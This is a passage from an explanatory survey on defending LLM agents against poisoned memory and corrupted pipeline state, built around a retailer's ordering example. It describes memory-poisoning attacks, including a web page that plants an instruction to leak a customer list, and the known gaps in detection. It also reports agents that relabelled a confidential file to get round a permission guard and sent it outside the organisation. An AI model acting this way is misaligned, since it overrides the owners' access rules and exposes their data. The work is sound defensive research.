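### Planning again without the memory

Another way to test a stored entry is to remove it, run the planner again and compare the plans. If the retailer's planner orders 1,300 units with the entry and 1,000 without it, the entry accounts for the difference. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so a fair comparison needs several runs with the entry and several without it.

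*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to attacks that plant false memories through ordinary conversation. For each harmful result, it removes one retrieved memory at a time, repeats the task and measures how much the harm decreases. It combines this score with one that flags memories contradicting similar ones, then deletes the most suspicious entries. In one task, planted memories caused agents to give wrong answers to questions containing the word "food". In the other, they steered shoppers looking for a toothbrush to a particular brand.

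The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Task | Model | Before the audit (%) | After, with 15–20% of memories planted (%) | After, with 24–25% planted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | GPT-4o | 70.0 | 0 | 60.0 |
| Questions | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Questions | DeepSeek | 70.0 | 0 or 10.0 | 70.0 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 86.7 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 80.0 | 0 | 80.0 |
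| Shopping | DeepSeek | 80.0 | 0 | 86.7 |

(Tan and colleagues report both values for DeepSeek on questions, in different tables.)

The method works very well until false memories make up about a quarter of the store, and then it nearly stops working. Tan and colleagues explain that the false memories begin to support one another. If three of the retailer's entries repeat 1,300, removing any one of them leaves two and doesn't change the plan, so each entry appears harmless. Removing all the entries from the same source together would avoid this, but only if the record shows where each entry came from.

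The experiment also gave the audit a clear definition of harm: a shopping run was harmful if the agent bought the attacker's chosen product. A retailer that already knew an order for 1,300 was harmful would not need the audit to detect the problem. Without that knowledge, it can only observe that the plans made with and without the memory differ. The plan that uses the memory may be better, for example if the memory contains a note about next week's holiday. And if the planner's fresh evidence consists of shipments, the planner will order 1,300 with or without the memory.

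### Planting known errors

Operators can estimate how many errors their detectors miss by inserting harmless ones and counting how many the detectors catch. The retailer could store a false demand figure for an invented product and check whether any part of the pipeline flags it. Because no supplier sells the product, the test can't lead to a real order.

Suppose the retailer plants 20 such errors and the pipeline catches 12. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. If the pipeline also caught nine real errors in the same period, the estimate implies about 15 real errors in total, six of them still undetected.

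This calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. A pipeline that misses a false demand figure of 1,300 would still catch a planted 13,000, because 13,000 breaks the budget rule, and the test would then overstate how many real errors the pipeline catches. Planted errors therefore have to resemble the ones that worry the operator. The codeword that Xie and colleagues used to measure spread would not work here, because it wasn't a claim about anything. *AgentCanary* (2026) comes closer, with 104 tasks that begin with a contaminated memory and an innocent-looking request. But its planted entries are unsafe rules and malicious instructions, and an agent that refuses those might still accept a wrong but ordinary-looking sales figure.

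The operator must also confirm that the planted errors reach the component under test. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* reports a similar fault in its own measurements of how often agents used their memory tools on harmless tasks. For one group of tasks, the memory had nothing to retrieve, so the test measured only whether agents followed an instruction to look. After the researchers fixed the fault and collected the data again, agents used the tools in all 720 runs. This matched the original 100% rate, but the researchers could not have known from the faulty data that it would.

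### Agreement that rises without new evidence

Confidence that grows without new evidence is a warning sign. *Martingale Score* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. If a rational forecaster is 70% confident today, the expected value of tomorrow's confidence is also 70%. New evidence may raise or lower it, but any change the forecaster expects on average should already be included in today's figure.

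To apply the test, an operator collects many pairs of earlier and later confidence levels and fits a line:

change in confidence = a + b × earlier confidence + random variation

A slope b of zero is consistent with rational updating. A positive slope means that strong beliefs tend to get stronger, which the paper calls entrenchment. A negative slope suggests overreaction. The retailer could run the test on its planner's confidence in stored demand figures, and look first at cases where confidence rose but the provenance records contain no new source.

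However, confidence is hard to measure. *Martingale Score* uses a language model to rate it, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that noisy ratings bias the slope. If a rating happens to be too high, the next one will probably be lower, which looks like over-reaction. When noise accounts for a fifth of the variance in the ratings and is not corrected for, a perfectly rational agent appears to over-react, with a slope of −0.2. An entrenched agent with a true slope of 0.25 appears to have a slope of zero, which hides its entrenchment from the operator.

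Even with perfect ratings, the test would miss the retailer's simplest failure, in which the planner compares a stored 1,300 with a recorded 1,300 each week. The planner has no reason to change its confidence, so the changes are all zero, the slope is zero, and the planner passes the test.

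## Preventing and repairing a corrupted state

Some corrupted states pass every test that relies on the record alone, so stopping a doubtful claim from becoming a stored fact is safer than searching for it later. The retailer's pipeline could have done this at two points, when the memory shortened the sales reading to "demand 1,300" and when the next planner used that line without any information about its source.

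### Fields that a summary cannot rewrite

Memory compressors can drop the word "unverified" because it is part of the text they shorten. To prevent this, a program can store each claim's source and verification status in separate fields. The language model may rewrite an entry's text, but only the program can change its source and status. When a model derives a new entry from older ones, the program copies their sources and gives the new entry the lowest verification status among them.

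| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2, a summary of entry 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "The feed showed 1,300 sales this week" | "Weekly demand is 1,300" |
| Origin | Sales feed | Sales feed |
| Derived from | None | Entry 1 |
| Status | Unverified | Unverified |

The summary still generalizes from one week's reading, but a later reader can see that it is based on a single unverified reading.

Under the lowest-status rule, a summary of twenty verified claims and one unverified claim counts as unverified. If a memory often merges entries, most of them would soon be marked unverified, and people might start ignoring the warning. Keeping claims separate avoids this but makes the memory longer.

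The fields also have no effect unless a later step acts on them. Hu's checkers often approved actions despite a visible warning, and written instructions to distrust unverified claims worked on only some models. A program that reads the status field and blocks the action doesn't depend on how a model interprets the warning.

### A guard that traces permission to its source

Abdullah X (2026) tested this kind of program on permissions in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*. In each simulated episode, a planning agent at one organisation, Alpha, holds a confidential file that needs a specialist's work. The agent can use Alpha's specialist or one at another organisation, Beta. Using Beta's specialist often earns a higher payoff, but the file may go to Beta only after approval or an authorised removal of sensitive content.

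The file has an original permission, which Alpha sets, and a current permission, which the software displays. In 24 scenarios, an ordinary change such as relabelling the file could switch the current permission to "allowed" while the original remained "forbidden". Four models worked through these scenarios under each of two guards, which gave 96 matched episodes.

A guard that checked the current permission allowed 22 forbidden transfers. A provenance guard, which checked the original permission and any legitimate changes to it, allowed none. The zero follows from the guard's design. The 22 transfers are more informative because they show how often models used the gap without being asked to look for one. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the policy blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and sent it to Beta.

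DeepSeek V3.2 made 18 of the 22 transfers and Mistral Small 4 made the other four. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini made none. In a smaller follow-up on scenarios with a strong conflict between payoff and policy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also broke the rule, in 25% of its episodes under the same guard. The agents' instructions told them which permission the guard would read, so the rate might be lower without that information.

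A detailed written rule stating that relabelling doesn't lift a restriction did as well as the provenance guard. Each had no violations in 384 episodes. Agents attempted none under the rule, whereas the guard had to block attempts in 51 episodes. The rule therefore interrupted agents less, but the guard would still work on a model that ignored the rule. Zero violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true violation rate of almost 1%.

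Tracing works well for permissions because Alpha decides whether its file may leave, so a permission that really comes from Alpha is valid. Tracing "1,300" to the sales feed shows where the number came from, but the feed can still be wrong because nobody decides what customers will buy.

### Memory that binds authority to origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) applies the same idea to everything an agent remembers. In Louck's example, a web page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. An agent reads the page and saves a note about it in its own words. Weeks later, a user asks about backups, and the agent finds what looks like its own harmless note and sends the list.

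The design prevents this with four rules:

- When an entry arrives, a monitoring program labels it by the channel it came through. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can justify a consequential action, such as a payment. The agent's own notes can only inform, and outside content can't justify any action.
- Anything derived from outside content inherits its label, even if an agent rewrites it or a trusted tool repeats it.
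- An outside claim can justify an action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user authorises that exact action. An authorisation works once, and only for the stated recipient and amount.
- The program logs each decision in a chain that reveals later changes.

To counter false corroboration, a program can avoid counting copies of one claim, or sources that share an owner or an upstream database, as separate confirmation. This works only if the program has information about the shared database. In a test where an attacker controlled two sources in the same domain, a monitor that only counted sources allowed 67% of the attacks, while one that checked domains allowed none. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, both monitors allowed 67%, and requiring a third source stopped the attacks.

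Louck then used a model checker, a program that explores every situation a set of rules can produce. The model was small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two sources. In all 3,270 reachable states, no outside claim justified a consequential action without the required confirmation. When Louck removed the labelling step, the checker found a violation.

This proves that the rules have no loophole in a model of that size. Louck also checked that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of slots and sessions, but no full machine proof exists yet. Both arguments assume that every label is correct when the entry arrives.

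In tests with eight language models, attacks that disguised the origin of a claim succeeded 68% of the time with no defence and never with the design in place, as the rules predict. The labels also survived in Mem0, a memory product that rewrites and merges its entries, because the monitoring program kept them in a separate record. This is the closest test of fields that a summary cannot rewrite, but it used only two attack scenarios and two legitimate ones.

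The design wouldn't have stopped the order for 1,300 units. The sales feed is the retailer's own tool, so its readings would be labeled as trusted and could justify an order immediately. To prevent the error, the retailer would have to require independent confirmation for trusted figures too. The system would then store the feed's 1,300 in memory as provisional until a door count matched it. If the door count was 1,000, the system would refer the discrepancy to a person.

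### Questions at handoffs and checks of form

A simpler precaution is to ask the sender about a message before passing it on. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small model that reads each handoff and decides whether to ask a question, what to ask and whom. They first sorted the handoff errors in 824 logs into four types: corrupted intermediate results (37%), missing information (29%), references that no longer point to the same thing (27%) and tasks given to an agent without the right skills (7%).

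Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing systems without changing how those systems assigned work. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, average accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. The gain of up to 4.69 points reported in the abstract comes from a version in which GPT-5 asked the questions. In one of the four systems, on a mathematics benchmark, AgentAsk added 8% to the running time and about 5% to the cost, while the GPT-5 version added 29% and 34%.

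AgentAsk appears to do best on missing information and corrupted results, where one question "resolved" 82.5% and 75.4% of cases, respectively. But a case counts as resolved if the module detects no need for another question, so a confident wrong answer would also count. At the retailer, the planner would answer yes to "Is weekly demand really 1,300?" because it has no other figure. "Where does 1,300 come from?" would be more useful, since the answer would restore the source missing from memory.

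A schema check is stricter but narrower. It tests whether data has the required form, such as a number in the demand field. *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines* (Asthana, DeLuca and Patel, 2026) describes a pipeline in which each stage reads only the entries it has declared in advance, and a program checks the stage's output before storing it. If the output fails, only that stage runs again. A person can also inspect a stored result, correct it and resume the pipeline from there.

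Asthana and colleagues tested recovery in a five-stage GPT-4 pipeline by deleting a required field from one stage's output. Repeating only that stage took 436 tokens on average, compared with 1,632 when the later stages ran again as well. A single prompt that did the whole task used 904 tokens each time it ran. The staged pipeline used 2,716 tokens in a normal run, so the single prompt used fewer tokens even when it had to run twice. All versions got the right answer in every run, so the experiment measured the tokens needed for recovery, not accuracy.

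The entry "demand: 1,300" is well formed, so a schema that checks only form would accept it. A schema that also requires a source and a verification status would reject the retailer's original line, which has neither. But it would accept the line with "source: sales feed, status: unverified" added, and it would also accept "verified" if a program wrote that without checking the figure. The structured handoffs in Barrak's study have the same limitation.

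Rerunning only the failed stage is safe when the check happens before anything else uses the output. If the retailer finds the error three weeks later, other entries and real deliveries already depend on that output.

### When the record is clean and the world is not

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested the obvious repair, which is to replace the wrong entry in an agent's history with the right one. They left the consequences of the mistake in place.

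Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals or venues. It searches for the right value for each square and then commits it. The researchers collected 319 situations in which an agent was two-thirds of the way through a task and had committed a wrong value. They saved each situation and had a new model continue from exactly that point. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued every situation four times, once for each version of the history, for a total of 2,552 runs.

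Every run started with the wrong value in the grid. Recovery is the share of the next squares needing work (usually three) that held the right value at the end. These squares included the wrongly filled one in 272 of the 319 situations.

| History given to the model | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1 |
| Unedited, plus a neutral note | 50.6 |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note | 65.8 |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7 |

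The truthful note named the mistaken action, gave the right value and stated that the grid was still wrong. The neutral note had the same length and position but no useful content, so adding a message doesn't by itself explain the difference between 51% and 66%. The rewritten history also contained the right value, yet recovery fell from 50% to 44%. Both effects appeared with both models.

The rewritten history didn't help, so agents don't simply copy the values they see. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that agents may use the history to work out what remains to be done, and don't revisit a square that it marks as done. This fits the loss on the falsely corrected square but doesn't easily explain the larger loss on other squares, which accounted for 4.1 of the 6.4 points lost.

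A further experiment tested which parts of the note mattered. A note with only the right value produced a gain of 11.7 points, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that identified the wrong action and value but gave no replacement had no clear effect. Flagging "demand 1,300" as wrong may therefore do little until someone supplies a better figure.

About three quarters of the note's benefit came from the square it named. In the 47 situations where that square wasn't scored, the note seemed to help GPT-5.5 and hurt Claude Sonnet 5.

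### When a receipt is false

In the second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the state of the database as well as the record, using AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications with a shared database. They froze 65 tasks just after an agent had changed the database, then kept or removed the change and gave the next model either the original success receipt or an invented failure receipt. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed, over 1,040 runs.

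| Receipt | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5 | 48.8 |
| Failure | 45.4 | 38.5 |

The models completed 45–49% of the tasks when the receipt was true and 28–39% when it was false. A success receipt lowered the completion rate by 17 percentage points when the change was missing and raised it by 10 when the change was there. The researchers ran the same test on six more models. The effect of the receipt clearly depended on the state of the database for six of the eight models by the researchers' stricter standard, and for all but GPT-4o-mini by the usual one.

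False failure receipts also caused duplicates. In tasks where the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same row again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. A retailer's agent could order the same goods twice this way.

Both experiments have limits that matter for repair. The truthful note came as a user's message, while the false correction appeared as the agent's own action, and some models catch errors more readily when a user seems to have made them. The researchers did not test a false note or a truthful rewrite, which would have separated the effect of honesty from that of format. In AppWorld, the failure receipt included a statement that no data had changed, but the success receipt had no equivalent. This difference may explain some of the duplicates.

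The AgentCE-Bench runs also had a limit of 24 steps, and 71% of them reached it. The limit probably didn't cause the result, because the gap between the two edits was larger after six steps. But when the researchers varied the record and the world together on AgentCE-Bench, the interaction between them was only 3.9 points and was clear for just one model.

The researchers created these mismatches, so the results don't show how common they are. But mismatches also occurred naturally in the AgentCE-Bench runs that supplied the frozen situations. Agents in those runs declared 1,074 tasks finished, and in 393 of these the grid held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set.

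### A repair order for the retailer

Neither experiment tested a complete repair, so the sequence of steps below is based partly on how the loop works. Suppose the retailer has recorded shipments as demand and therefore ordered 1,300 units in each of three weeks. It has 900 surplus units in the storeroom, and the supplier hasn't yet shipped a fourth order for 1,300. A clerk counting at the door has just estimated weekly demand at 1,000 units.

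1. **Stop new writes.** The memory stops accepting demand figures for this product, and the executor stops sending orders based on them. Otherwise the pipeline would keep producing new entries from the error while people were tracing the old ones. The other products can continue as normal, and the logs should keep running.

2. **Find the earliest wrong claim.** An investigator starts with the latest entry and follows its sources back. The third week's figure came from a shipment, which came from an order, which came from the previous week's figure, and so on back to the feed that counted 300 sales twice. Correcting only the latest entry would leave the older ones in memory, where a search could find them again. The trace also reveals a separate fault, the rule that records shipments as demand.

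3. **Mark its descendants.** These include the later demand figures, the approvals, the fourth order and perhaps next month's budget. The investigator marks them as doubtful instead of deleting them, because some may still be right. The supplier is still on the approved list, for example. Deleting the orders would also remove the explanation for the 900 units in the storeroom. If the entries have no recorded sources, the safest course is to mark every demand figure since the first bad reading.

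4. **Correct the world where possible.** The retailer cancels the fourth order and asks whether the supplier will take back the surplus. Suppose it won't. If no receipt arrives for the cancellation, someone should look up the order in the supplier's system before trying again, since a missing receipt doesn't prove that the cancellation failed.

5. **Append a truthful correction.** The original entries stay, and the new one reads: "Demand was 1,000 a week by door count, not 1,300. The feed counted 300 sales twice. Three orders of 1,300 arrived, 900 surplus units remain, and the fourth order is cancelled." This step comes after the cancellation because an entry that reported it too early would be another false success receipt.

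6. **Re-run the affected decisions.** The planner now starts from a demand of 1,000 and a stock of 900, so it orders 100 units, leaving aside any safety stock. Re-running a decision doesn't mean repeating its action. The first three orders should each have been 1,000, but the retailer needs only to make up the difference between those orders and what it received.

7. **Confirm by outside measurement.** If the repair worked, the clerk should count about 1,000 sales in the coming week, and the storeroom should be nearly empty at the end of it. A large difference would point to another error. The memory can accept demand figures again once the repaired feed agrees with the count.

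If someone had cleaned the record by overwriting every 1,300 with 1,000, the books would have shown three orders of 1,000 and no surplus. The planner would then have ordered another 1,000 units, and the 900 surplus units would have stayed in the storeroom.

The sixth step can also restart the loop. If the retailer still records shipments as demand, it will record the order for 100 units as "demand 100", and the following week's shelves will be almost empty. The rule that turns shipments into demand therefore has to change before the planner sends the new order.

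### Selective repair or full rollback

A rollback returns the pipeline to a saved state from before the error and runs everything again. It is simpler than the repair above because nobody has to trace what was derived from the error, but it also discards correct work from the same period that the repair would keep, such as a supplier's new address or accurate figures for other products.

*Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 9,000 tasks in 30 open-source applications. Its program, also called Dittany, works out which results a task needs, what conditions each must meet and which results depend on others. When a result fails its conditions, the program either repeats the step that produced it or changes the remaining plan, and keeps the results that still pass.

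In one example, five people want a seven-day trip for at most $3,000. The agents choose lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720, which together exceed the budget by $600. Each choice is valid by itself, so repeating the final step with the same options wouldn't help. Dittany keeps the route and transport, then searches for other lodging and finds some for $1,980, reducing the total to $2,700.

| Method | Tasks correct (%) | Tokens used (millions) |
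|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.0 | 318 |
| Repeated rollback | 58.2 | 431 |
| Dittany | 84.8 | 375 |

Averaged over all the tasks, rollback cost a third more than no repair and had almost no benefit, partly because it did very badly in some applications. A programming assistant called Devyan got every task wrong with rollback but 70% right with no repair, so rollback probably didn't work properly with that application. In the five applications built with LangGraph, rollback did slightly better than Dittany, with 80.3% of tasks correct compared with 77.3%.

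Repairing only the current step left 52.5% of tasks correct, which was worse than no repair. The share rose to 84.8% when Dittany could also change the rest of the plan. This somewhat supports tracing an error to its origin before fixing anything.

Dittany missed 21% of the failures and raised 499 false alarms, about one in eight of the runs that had nothing wrong. On 431 tasks, the application succeeded without repair but failed with Dittany. Some of these losses may be chance differences between two runs, but an operator would still have to accept them in return for the 2,838 tasks that succeeded only with Dittany.

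Dittany would not help with the retailer's order. It takes its conditions from the user's request and the application's own documents, so an order that fits the forecast and the budget would pass. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that effects outside the system that the program can't observe can prevent the checks a repair needs.

Similarly, rollback doesn't undo effects outside the system. If the retailer restored its memory to the day before the first order, the record would contain no orders, but 900 surplus units would still be in the storeroom. As with the false failure receipt, the record would be missing a change that really happened. Full rollback is a reasonable choice when the entries have no sources to trace and none of the affected actions has had effects outside the system. Otherwise, someone has to reconcile the restored record with the actual state of the world.

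### Irreversible actions and the cost of caution

Some actions can't be undone. A retailer can't return fish that has spoiled, and nobody can make a recipient forget a confidential file. In such cases the fourth step of the repair can only compensate for the damage, so verification has to come before the action.

Louck recommends requiring two independent sources for routine, reversible actions, more than two for actions that are irreversible or have wide effects, and the user's direct authorisation for the most serious actions. But in Louck's tests, with a threshold of two, a person had to approve every legitimate action based on an outside claim that had only one trusted confirmation. Louck doesn't know how often two independent sources exist in practice.

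Confirming every order can be a large burden. If a retailer ordered 1,000 products each week and spent two minutes confirming each order, the work would take about 33 hours a week. People who approve hundreds of correct orders in a row may also stop reading them, and their approvals would then be little more reliable than the original checker's.

A rough calculation can show where a check is worth its cost. Suppose 1% of stored demand figures are 300 units too high and a reliable door count costs $20. If surplus units keep well and cost $2 each to store, the error costs $600 in one week. At a 1% probability, the expected loss is $6, so the count isn't worthwhile. If the units spoil and cost $10 each, the expected loss rises to $30 and the count is worthwhile.

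The loop changes this result if the pipeline would repeat the error for five weeks before anyone noticed. The error would then cost $3,000 even for the durable goods, and the expected loss would again be $30. Someone who judged each order separately would skip a count that was worth making.

Refusing a correct order also has drawbacks. In Abdullah X's experiment, seven of the 51 episodes in which the provenance guard blocked an attempt never reached a permitted result, even though the agent could always ask for approval. At the retailer, blocking the whole order while a clerk checks the forecast could leave the shelves empty. The retailer could instead order 1,000 units immediately and hold back the disputed 300 until the count is finished. This would avoid a surplus if demand is 1,000, though the shop might run short for a day or two at the end of the week if demand is 1,300.
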